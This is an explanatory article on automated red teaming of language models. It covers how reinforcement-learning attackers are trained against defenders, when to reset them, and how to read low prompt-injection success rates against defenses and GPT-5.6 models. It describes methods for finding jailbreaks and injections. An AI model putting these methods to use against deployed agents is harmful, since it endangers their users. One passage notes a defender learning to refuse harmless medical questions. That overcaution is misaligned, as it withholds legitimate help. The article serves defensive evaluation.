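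Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tested whether the attacks it found for each defender also worked on the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders. The test did not include an attacker trained on a single defender, so it does not measure how much variety the other eight added.

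Training against a population of defenders keeps the attacker learning, but it does not directly fix the lack of reward signal from the most robust defender. The attacker has to learn something from the other defenders that eventually works against that one.

### Bringing back older versions of the defender

In co-training, the easier defenders can be checkpoints, copies of the defender saved earlier in the run. A checkpoint saved before a recent patch should still be vulnerable to some of the attacks the patch blocks.

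Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time on the current defender and 10% of the time on an older checkpoint. With 96 goals and 16 attacks on each, training on the current defender alone gives about 1.5 informative groups per step. If half the goals use the older checkpoint, the total rises to about 40, but the number from the current defender falls by half, to less than one. To make up for this, training on the older checkpoint would have to raise the success rate on the current defender to about 0.2%.

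The attacker may focus on weaknesses the developer has already fixed. An older checkpoint mainly lacks what the defender has learned since, so attacks that beat only the checkpoint are often ones that later training has blocked. A weakened copy like *Auto-RT*'s differs from the current defender because fine-tuning has made it more likely to give harmful answers in general.

Old attacks can still be useful if the defender forgets how to block them. An attacker that keeps training against older defender checkpoints is more likely to retain these attacks and detect when one starts working again. This training only preserves the attacker's skills, so the developer also has to keep training the defender on old attacks to stop it from forgetting.

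OpenAI trained the full GPT-Red against a set of past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from this training on other GPT models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Older models can therefore provide more frequent reward. But GPT-Red trained against older models and a variety of defenders together, so its results do not show how much the older models contributed.

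### When mixing should help

Training against both defenders should help when attacks that work on the easy defender overlap with those that could work on the hard one. Suppose 10% of the attacker's initial attempts beat the easy defender and 0.1% beat the hard one. The attacker learns to write only attacks that beat the easy defender, without changing how often it writes each of these attacks relative to the others. The table shows the effect on the hard defender.

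| Overlap between successful attacks | New ASR on hard defender | Informative groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack that beats the hard defender also beats the easy one | 1% | 15% |
| Success on one is unrelated to success on the other | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| No attack beats both | 0% | 0% |

If every attack that beats the robust defender also beats the weakened one, training against the weakened defender makes success against the robust one ten times as common. If no attack beats both, that training removes the few successes the attacker had against the robust defender. Real attackers also narrow to a few kinds of attack, so even in the first case they may drop the kinds that would have worked on the robust defender.

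A developer facing a cold start cannot measure this overlap in advance, because it has no successful attacks on the hard defender. Testing a fully trained attacker on the hard defender can also miss the overlap. Wen and colleagues' attacker for the easy defender had a 0% success rate on GPT-4o, yet joint training with the same easy defender reached 98%. Testing the attacker at several points during training is safer, since useful attacks may appear only briefly.

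If the attacker beats the easy defender almost every time but still never beats the hard one, it can learn little more from the easy defender. The developer can then replace the easy defender with a more robust one that the attacker beats only some of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B with HoS at medium effort, the SecAlign version would be a reasonable choice, because attacks developed against it worked on the HoS version 10% of the time.

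## Resetting the attacker

The remedies so far keep the current attacker and try to increase its reward. A reset instead returns the attacker to an earlier or untrained state. This can make sense when the attacker's own training is what prevents it from earning reward, as with a stranded attacker, which keeps relying on an approach that the defender has learned to block.

### What a reset changes

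A reset can affect the attacker's weights, the optimiser's state and any stored attempts.

The attacker's weights hold what it has learned. Because the attacker is a language model, a reset restores its pretrained weights rather than random ones, so it can still write sensible text. If training changed only an adapter, discarding the adapter is enough to reset the attacker.

The optimiser's state consists of running averages of recent gradients. Clearing it leaves the attacker's behaviour unchanged and affects only the next few updates. Tava clears the state before every attacker update and raises the learning rate gradually over the first four steps, because the new averages are unreliable at first. Tava's runs never reset the attacker's weights.

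Some algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a store of past attacks and their rewards, and train on it repeatedly. When the defender changes, those rewards go out of date. An attack that scored 0.9 last week may score zero today, but training on the old record still makes the attacker more likely to produce it.

### Active Attacks

The main example of resets in red teaming comes from Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*. Their attacker is a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the method separately against four defenders with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The judge, Llama Guard 2, estimates the probability that the defender's answer is harmful, and this probability is the reward. Training goes like this:

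1. The attacker trains against the current defender for 1,000 steps. The program stores every attack in a replay buffer and copies the successful ones to a separate dataset.
2. The defender writes a refusal to each attack in the dataset, after an instruction to refuse. The program then fine-tunes the defender on these refusals.
3. The program returns the attacker to its reference weights and empties the replay buffer, but keeps the dataset of successful attacks.
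4. The new attacker trains against the updated defender, and the cycle repeats. There are five rounds of attacker training, with four defender updates between them.
5. A final attacker learns to imitate the successful attacks from all five rounds. The researchers sample 1,024 attacks from it and use them to train the final defender.

The intermediate defenders serve only to push each new attacker towards different weaknesses. Yun and colleagues train the final defender on the attacks from all the rounds together, so that it doesn't depend on the order in which the attackers found them.

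With the Qwen defender, attacker training took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and the defender updates added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.76%. The variety of the attacks rose with each of the first five rounds, then levelled off.

#### Why a specialised attacker gets stuck

Yun and colleagues train the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method designed to find many good attacks instead of only the best one. Its target is to write each attack x with a probability proportional to

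R(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model would write x, r(x) is the average reward and β is 0.1. An attack with a reward of 1 therefore gets about 22,000 times as much weight as an equally natural attack with a reward of 0.

Suppose the reference model uses one approach in 1% of its attacks, and that approach always works. Its other attacks work 1% of the time. An attacker that reaches the target specialises in the successful approach, using it 99.5% of the time. If the defender then blocks that approach completely, the specialised attacker succeeds in about 0.005% of its attempts, compared with 0.99% for the reference model. With 96 goals per step and 16 attacks on each, the reference model would produce about 14 informative groups per step, while the specialised attacker would produce about one every 13 steps.

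The training objective does little to free the attacker. It minimises

(log p(x) + log Z − log R(x))²

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x and Z is a constant that the program learns during training. If nearly all the sampled attacks use the blocked approach, log R(x) drops by the same amount for all of them, and the program can match this by lowering log Z. The attacker's own probabilities need not change. GRPO has a similar problem, because subtracting the group's mean removes a drop in reward that every attack shares. Resetting the weights gets around this by making the other approaches common again.

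### What the 400-fold gain means

Yun and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker by training one defender on each method's attacks, then testing each defender against the other method's attacks. With Qwen as the defender, the new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the defender trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, while the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the defender trained on the new method's. The reported gain of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two rates.

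The abstract of *Active Attacks* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, describes this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%. The two rates come from different attackers on different defenders, although the wording suggests that one attacker became 400 times as successful against the same defender. The ratio is also very sensitive to chance. If each of the three runs tested 1,024 attacks, 0.07% is about two successes in total. One more success would have lowered the ratio to about 320, and one fewer would have raised it to about 960. For the other defenders, the ratio was about 40 with Gemma and 120 with Mistral, and it is undefined with Llama because one of the two rates was zero.

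The success rates themselves are more informative. The table averages them over the four defenders.

| Attacks used to train the defender | ASR of GFlowNet attacks | ASR of attacks from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| GFlowNet attacks | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Attacks from the new method | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The new method's attacks succeeded slightly less often against the original defenders than those of the older GFlowNet method, but they have the advantage of variety. A defender trained on the GFlowNet attacks blocks almost all attacks of that kind but remains vulnerable to many others, while a defender trained on the new attacks blocks nearly all attacks from both methods. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 31.28% for the Qwen defender has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across the three runs.

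Some of the variety may come from the judge's mistakes. Published examples of successful attacks include a question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the judge classified as harmful specialised advice. As the defender learns to block real attacks, the judge's false positives make up a larger share of the remaining reward, and a fresh attacker will find those too. The defender then learns to refuse harmless questions. Yun and colleagues found that the Qwen defender's results on six general benchmarks changed little, but these do not test whether it refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

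#### No separate test of the reset

Yun and colleagues did not test the reset separately from the defender updates in the paper or its appendices. They compared their new method, which uses both, with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker, which uses neither. They also added both together to two other reinforcement learning algorithms, and the resulting attacks were again harder to block.

Much of the gain could come from the defender updates rather than the reset. The updates remove the reward for familiar attacks, and in Tava's follow-up study, they delayed the loss of variety even though the attacker kept its weights. Measuring what the reset adds would require a run that updates the defender on the same schedule without resetting the attacker. Another run could reset the attacker's weights but keep the replay buffer.

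Resetting the attacker without updating the defender would probably achieve little. The fresh attacker would face the same defender, and the same attack would still be the easiest to find.

### Resets in earlier reinforcement learning

AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II, used resets to keep finding weaknesses in its own players. DeepMind (2019) explained that a good training partner exposes a player's flaws instead of trying to beat every possible opponent. AlphaStar therefore trained its main players alongside "exploiters" designed to find such flaws.

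Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three sets of rules:

- **Main agents** never reset.
- **Main exploiters** train against the main agents. When one beats all three of them in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the program saves a frozen copy and resets the exploiter.
- **League exploiters** look for weaknesses shared by all the saved players. Each time the program saves a copy of one, there is a 25% chance that it also resets the exploiter.

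The frozen copies stay in the pool of opponents, so resetting the exploiter does not discard the strategy it found. The dataset of successful attacks serves the same purpose in *Active Attacks*.

A reset exploiter returns to a version trained on human games, which ranked above 84% of human players. If its chance of beating the current main agents is below 20%, it can also train against their older versions. AlphaStar chooses an older version with a probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of winning. This weight is 0.25 for a version it beats half the time, about 0.05 for one it beats 5% of the time, and zero for one it never beats. AlphaStar combined resets with this curriculum, which made a cold start less likely.

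In a simplified version of the system, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,540 to 1,693. Adding league exploiters too raised it to 1,824. These experiments do not show how much the resets contributed to the gains. In the full system, the main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. A freshly reset attacker may likewise do worse against each new defender.

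#### The primacy bias

Resets can also help when the opponent stays the same. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks learning to play Atari games or control simulated robots can overfit to their earliest experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. They call this the primacy bias.

In an extreme test, a network collected 100 data points and was updated 100,000 times on them before normal training began. It never recovered, even after almost a million new data points. In another test, a network trained with nine updates per simulation step performed poorly, but a new network with the same settings learned quickly from the first network's stored experience. This showed that the first network had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

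Their remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer. This improved the average results of all three algorithms they tested. In one task with sparse reward, a network had stopped improving even though it reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. With resets, the same algorithm learned to do the task almost perfectly.

These results only partly carry over to language-model attackers, because the benefit of resets depends heavily on how often the algorithm reuses its data. With 32 updates per step, resets raised one algorithm's average score from 301 to 651, but with one update per step, they lowered it from 500 to 401. Tava's attacker trains on each attack only once, so it should be less prone to this kind of overfitting than an attacker with a replay buffer.

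The cause of the problem may also differ. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that later research puts less emphasis on early overfitting and more on measurable changes inside the network, such as neurons that stop responding. These changes make it harder for the network to learn. A stranded attacker may still be able to learn but never write an attack that succeeds.

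The two methods also treat stored attempts in opposite ways. Nikishin and colleagues keep the replay buffer when they reset layers. They found that emptying it too meant learning almost from scratch, and the old experience stayed accurate because their simulated environments never changed. Yun and colleagues empty the buffer because the defender has changed and the old rewards no longer apply.

### When to reset and when to keep the attacker

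The strongest evidence for keeping a trained attacker comes from training against frontier defenders. Yin and colleagues' attacker needed a warm start at each stage to make progress against the GPT-5.6 models, and resetting it to its original weights would have brought back the cold start. In GPT-Red's controlled experiments, later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every defender, and Wallace and colleagues report no resets.

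GPT-Red also shows how much skill a reset could erase. The full-scale attacker started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, which was already good at red teaming without special training. Wallace and colleagues compared the two on ten tasks in which the attacker had to make a coding agent leak data. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. Resetting GPT-Red to GPT-5.5 would not cause a cold start on the easy tasks, but it would discard the results of a very expensive training run, including the skill needed for the harder tasks.

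Training can also make an attacker perform worse than its untrained version, as Nellessen and Kachman found with three of the five defenders in their transfer test. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on how each performs against the current defender.

| Untrained attacker | Trained attacker | Better choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes succeeds | Never succeeds | Reset | Nellessen and Kachman's attacker on Claude 3 Haiku (1.2% before training, 0% after) |
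| Never succeeds | Sometimes succeeds | Keep | Yin and colleagues' attacker at the start of the Terra stage |
| Sometimes succeeds | Sometimes succeeds | Depends on the rates and the variety of the attacks | Nellessen and Kachman's attacker on Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.3% before, 56.0% after) |
| Never succeeds | Never succeeds | Neither, until an easier defender supplies some reward | Yin and colleagues' attacker on Terra after training only on GPT-5-nano |

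A developer can find out which row applies by running both attackers on the same goals. In Tava's setup, a batch is 1,536 attacks, so one batch from each attacker would total 3,072, far fewer than a training run uses. Even if every attack in a batch fails, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.2%.

When both attackers sometimes succeed, the one with the higher success rate may still produce fewer informative groups if its successes are concentrated on a few goals. But the reset attacker has to relearn basic skills. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' reasoning model would have to learn again to stop holding back from writing attacks.

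The test for resetting the attacker must use the current defender. Tava's program ends a run if the attacker's ASR@8 on the development goals once reached 50% but has been at or below 10% at each of the last four checkpoints. It measures ASR@8 against the original defender, so the rule detects an attacker that has lost its abilities. An attacker that still succeeds against the original defender but fails against the latest one would not trigger the rule, even though it is the one most likely to need a reset.

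### Between a full reset and none

A developer can also reset the attacker only partway, to an earlier checkpoint that may have learned the basic skills without narrowing much. In one of Tava's runs, the attacker after eight updates was slightly more varied than the untrained attacker, with a diversity retention of 1.08, and its ASR@1 against the original defender had risen by at least 10 percentage points. By the end of the run, ASR@1 had risen by 81 points, but diversity retention had fallen to 0.63. If the defender had then blocked the approach the attacker used most, the checkpoint from the eighth update would have been a natural place to restart. Not every run has such a good checkpoint. In the other two, retention had already fallen to 0.84 and 0.79 after eight updates.

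A reset may also be unnecessary if the loss of variety is temporary. In the same run, diversity retention recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates and then fell again.

Another option is to train several attackers and reset only one, as AlphaStar did with its exploiters. The others keep their skill while the reset attacker looks for weaknesses they have stopped exploring. If the reset attacker faces a cold start, the developer loses only that attacker's share of the attack budget. However, if two attackers split a fixed budget evenly, each gets half as many attempts as a single attacker would, which makes rare successes harder to find.

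A reset attacker might do better if it is given a specific goal. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with assigned goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's original exploiters. Red teaming could similarly assign each new attacker a different kind of attack, so that it does not return to the most familiar one.

A developer can also reset the attacker's weights but keep its stored attacks. The developer would first have to rerun those attacks against the current defender and update their rewards. Any attack that still works gives the reset attacker a success to learn from, which could prevent a cold start. If the defender blocks them all, the attacker gets no successes from them. GRPO normally trains on attacks that the current attacker has just written, so using stored ones would require either modifying GRPO or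 first briefly training the attacker to imitate them.

A fresh attacker that learns by imitating a narrow set of old attacks may produce narrow attacks too, which is the problem the reset was meant to fix. Yun and colleagues avoid this risk by leaving imitation until the end, when the dataset contains attacks from five separately trained attackers.

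## What a low attack success rate does and does not show

A success rate of zero does not show why an attacker is failing. The defender may be robust, but the attacker may also be too weak to find the remaining weaknesses, may keep repeating attacks that the defender has learned to block, or may have made too few attempts to hit on a rare success. A developer can start to separate these causes by attacking the same defender in a new way.

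| Cause of the zeros | Same attacker, many more attempts | Untrained copy of the attacker | Stronger or differently trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust defender | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak attacker | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Attacker repeats blocked attacks | Fails | Sometimes succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Too few attempts | Sometimes succeeds | May succeed | Probably succeeds sooner |

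The causes of a low attack success rate can overlap, so a real result may have more than one. One verified success by any attacker shows that the defender has a weakness, but failed attacks can't rule one out, however many there are, because an untried attacker might still succeed.

### Zero successes in 1,800 attempts

In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. If every attempt has the same chance of succeeding, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 0.17%, because (1 − 0.0017)^1800 is about 5%. For any long run of n failures, the limit is roughly 3/n.

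The attacker made ten attempts at each of 180 tasks, so what the limit means depends on the question:

- **The average over these 180 tasks:** The limit of 0.17% holds even if some tasks are easier than others. For a given average, uneven success rates make an unbroken run of failures less likely.
- **One particular task:** Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% on that task.
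- **New tasks of the same kind:** The limit is looser, because repeated attempts at one task reveal little about others. If the attacker either always or never breaks a given task, the test amounts to 180 attempts, and the limit is about 1.7%.

The limit could be even looser for new tasks, because the 560 cases in AgentDyn, the benchmark in this test, come from only 60 user tasks. Cases that share a user task may succeed or fail together.

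These limits apply to one attacker. Yin and colleagues later attacked the same 180 tasks with another attacker, built on the same 4-billion-parameter base model but also trained against GPT-5.6-Luna and then Terra. It succeeded in 29.2% of attempts (about 525 of 1,800). Across all 560 cases, its ASR@10 was 45.0%. The defender was the same model, so the earlier attacker's zero success rate reflected that attacker's weakness.

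Of the causes in the table, a weak attacker best explains the first attacker's low success rate. Training an untrained copy directly against Terra also ended with no successes, so the training on GPT-5-nano had probably not suppressed an approach that worked. A full stage of training against Terra, with thousands of further attempts, raised the first attacker's ASR@10 on these tasks to only 2.2%. The weakness came from the attacker's training and not its size, since the successful attacker was no larger.

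### When a failed attack is informative

A failed attack is strong evidence of robustness only if the attacker would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable defender. Suppose a developer thinks a defender is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable. If the attacker would break a vulnerable defender 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the defender is vulnerable from 50% to 9%. If the attacker would break a vulnerable defender only 10% of the time, the probability falls to just 47%.

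Yin and colleagues' results show that two defenders can both resist weak attacks and still differ greatly in robustness. On AgentDyn, a fixed template and an untrained attacker both scored 0% against DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.6-flash. But the attacker trained on Terra reached an ASR@10 of 95.4% against DeepSeek and 21.8% against Gemini.

They also tested SecOPD, which trains models to resist attackers that adapt to a defense. Against a Qwen model trained this way, the template succeeded 3.6% of the time and the untrained attacker never succeeded. The attacker trained on Terra reached an ASR@10 of 87.1% without training on the Qwen model.

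### Twelve defenses under stronger attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that published defenses had often been tested weakly. They attacked 12 defenses, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own evaluations. Such evaluations often rely on fixed sets of known attacks or on general-purpose search methods with small compute budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, used far more computing power, and reached success rates above 90% against most of them.

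The next table covers seven of the defenses, each applied to two models on a subset of AgentDojo. It compares the benchmark's fixed attack template with a search in which a language model revises earlier attacks, using up to 800 queries per case.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
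| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A developer who combined any of these defenses with GPT-5 Mini and tested only the template would have seen an attack success rate of zero, but not because of the defense. For cases the search eventually broke on GPT-5 Mini, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 38 to 110, depending on the defense, so a limit of ten queries would have missed at least half of those cases.

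The other five defenses did no better:

- **Meta-SecAlign:** Its developers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search reached 96%.
- **Data Sentinel:** Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning got past it in every case.
- **StruQ:** A trained attacker also succeeded in every case.
- **RPO and Circuit Breakers:** Trained attackers succeeded 98% and 100% of the time against these two jailbreak defenses.

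The search's failures did not prove robustness either. Nasr and colleagues tested 29 scenarios with both the search and a human competition that had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search broke 69% of the scenarios, and the participants together broke all of them. So in about nine scenarios, people found a weakness in a defender that had withstood up to 800 automated queries. This comparison favours the humans, because many people started independently on each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

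#### A plateau that ended

The attack on Data Sentinel also shows why a flat training curve can mislead. The attacker's scores stayed uniformly low until midway through training, then rose sharply once a few attacks had partly worked. If Nasr and colleagues had stopped during the plateau, they could have concluded that Data Sentinel was robust.

Against other defenses, the scores rose more gradually, so long plateaus followed by sudden gains may be uncommon. This attacker also had a graded reward, so some failures could score higher than others. If every failure had received a reward of 0, the same plateau might have lasted much longer. A rising score can also be misleading, as when the attacker raised its score against StruQ by repeating a string.

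### GPT-Red and the later attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections succeeded less than 4% of the time, but they don't specify which of the three GPT-5.6 models this figure covers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol is the flagship, Terra is a cheaper model, and Luna is the fastest and most cost-efficient.

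OpenAI added results for each model to the system card on August 3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists them, and all three rates are below 4%. The choice of model therefore cannot explain why Yin and colleagues found much higher rates on Luna and Terra. The table compares the two tests. For Yin and colleagues' test, it uses the results of their attacker against Terra after the attacker's final training stage.

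| | OpenAI's test with GPT-Red | Yin and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 2.94% | ASR@1 69.6%, ASR@10 93.8% |
| Terra | 3.32% | ASR@1 18.3%, ASR@10 45.0% |
| Sol | 3.77% | ASR@1 2.9%, ASR@10 7.3% |
| Scenarios | Similar to those in a 2025 prompt injection competition | AgentDyn |
| Metric | Successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender | Share of attempts that succeed (ASR@1) or of cases broken within ten (ASR@10) |
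| Reasoning effort | Roughly high, according to the GPT-Red paper | Medium |
| Can the attacker revise an attack after a trial run? | Yes | No |
| Had the attacker trained against GPT-5.6? | No, only against models up to GPT-5.5 | Yes, against Luna and Terra but not Sol |

Reasoning effort explains very little of the gap. Yin and colleagues tested the same attacker on Terra at low, medium and high effort, and the attacker's ASR@10 was 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%, respectively.

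The metric could matter much more. An attacker that breaks every scenario on its thirtieth query and then stops has a success rate of only 3.3% per query. OpenAI's percentages are therefore compatible with anything from a few broken scenarios to many. They are closer to ASR@1 than to ASR@10, but not quite the same as either, because GPT-Red can use early queries to explore.

The attack success rate also depends on the benchmark. On AgentDojo, the ASR@1 was 41.7% for the attacker trained on Luna and 10.4% for the one trained on Terra, each against the model it had trained on last. Both rates are lower than on AgentDyn but still well above GPT-Red's. The scenarios from the 2025 competition may be harder to attack than either benchmark.

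Training against the defender probably explains much of the gap. On Terra, it helped raise Yin and colleagues' success rate from zero to 29.2% on the same tasks with the same base model. GPT-Red was at a disadvantage because it had not trained against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A low success rate in that situation partly shows that the defender has learned to resist a familiar attacker. In the cross-test in *Active Attacks*, defenders similarly blocked nearly all attacks of the kind they had trained on but remained vulnerable to others.

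Wallace and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by keeping some tasks and attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. Between 11% and nearly 50% of the attacks in these tests succeeded, far above 4%, although some were included because they had worked well before.

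The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. Luna has the lowest success rate in OpenAI's test and by far the highest in Yin and colleagues'. The models differ by less than one percentage point in OpenAI's test, which may be noise, but a developer who used those differences to choose the safest model could easily choose the wrong one.

The results are consistent. GPT-Red rarely succeeded per query in its scenarios, and a much smaller attacker that had trained on Luna and Terra often succeeded in other scenarios. The rate of under 4% is not an upper limit for other attackers.

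The 7.3% success rate on Sol shows that attacks developed on Terra sometimes transfer. It isn't an upper limit, because the attacker had not trained against Sol. An attacker trained on Sol might do much better, but nobody has shown that it would.

### Why low rates can still be good evidence

Robustness can improve, and low attack success rates are informative. Newer OpenAI models resist many attacks that worked on older ones. On a set of known attacks through search and function calls, the system card gives scores of 0.423 for GPT-5.1, 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. Wallace and colleagues report that the defender's success rate against attacks that imitate its reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

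GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition. One appeared to succeed, but that was a grading error. People wrote these attacks for earlier models, so the result shows that attackers cannot simply reuse them against GPT-5.6. It does not show how the model would fare against people who could adapt their attacks to it.

GPT-Red is also a much stronger test than a fixed template. According to OpenAI's plain-language account, when GPT-Red and human red-teamers attacked GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. A defender that resists GPT-Red has therefore passed a demanding test, even if the attacker is familiar.

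Yin and colleagues tested their Terra attacker on two versions of Meta's Muse Spark without training it on either. Its attack success rate within ten attempts (ASR@10) was 35.5% on version 1.2 and 22.0% on version 1.3, which Meta says is more resistant to prompt injection. The attacker trained further on version 1.2 also did worse on version 1.3, but still broke most cases within ten attempts.

The same Terra attacker had an ASR@1 of 71.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash and 2.9% on Sol. Since the attacker often succeeds against DeepSeek-v4-flash, its low success rate on Sol is evidence that Sol is harder to attack. Sol still completed 75.0% of the users' tasks while under attack, so the low rate did not come from Sol not doing the tasks.

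A low rate can also follow from a system's design. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text. Injected text cannot change that plan, so attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the study's scenarios. That guarantee justifies more confidence than a long series of failed attacks, but it covers only tasks the agent can plan in advance, and these defenses noticeably reduce usefulness.

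### What a report of a low rate should state

Readers can interpret a low success rate only if the report describes the whole test. It should include:

- **The exact defender.** The report should give the model's version, its reasoning effort and any filters around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, distinguishes between July and August versions of Sol and Luna that were in use at the same time in different products. A name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" is therefore not specific enough.
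- **The attacker's history.** Readers need to know which model it started from, whether it trained against this defender and whether the defender trained on its attacks.
- **The attacker's access and knowledge.** The search by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON on a Llama model 76% of the time without knowing how the defense worked, and 95% of the time when it knew.
- **The number of cases, the attempts at each and the formula for the percentage.** Both ASR@1 and the share of cases broken at least once are useful. In one challenge in the human competition, with Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% of submissions worked, but even one success is enough to show a weakness. A result of zero needs an upper limit that takes repeated attempts at the same case into account.
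- **A test of the attacker on a defender with known weaknesses.** If it fails there too, its failure on the new defender is uninformative.
- **Results from other kinds of attacker.** These should include a fresh copy of the trained attacker, a differently trained model and, where possible, skilled people who know how the defense works.
- **The point at which training stopped.** The number of informative groups near the end helps to show whether the attacker was still learning. In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues found that the average reward under standard GRPO stalled near zero, while under their own method it rose steadily against the same defender.
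- **The judge's error rate.** OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol, or one in 2,000. At that level, a judge that wrongly records one failure in a thousand as a success would produce more false successes than real ones. Mistakes in the other direction could hide the few real successes.
- **The defender's usefulness.** Protect AI's filter cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, while the search still succeeded 90% of the time.
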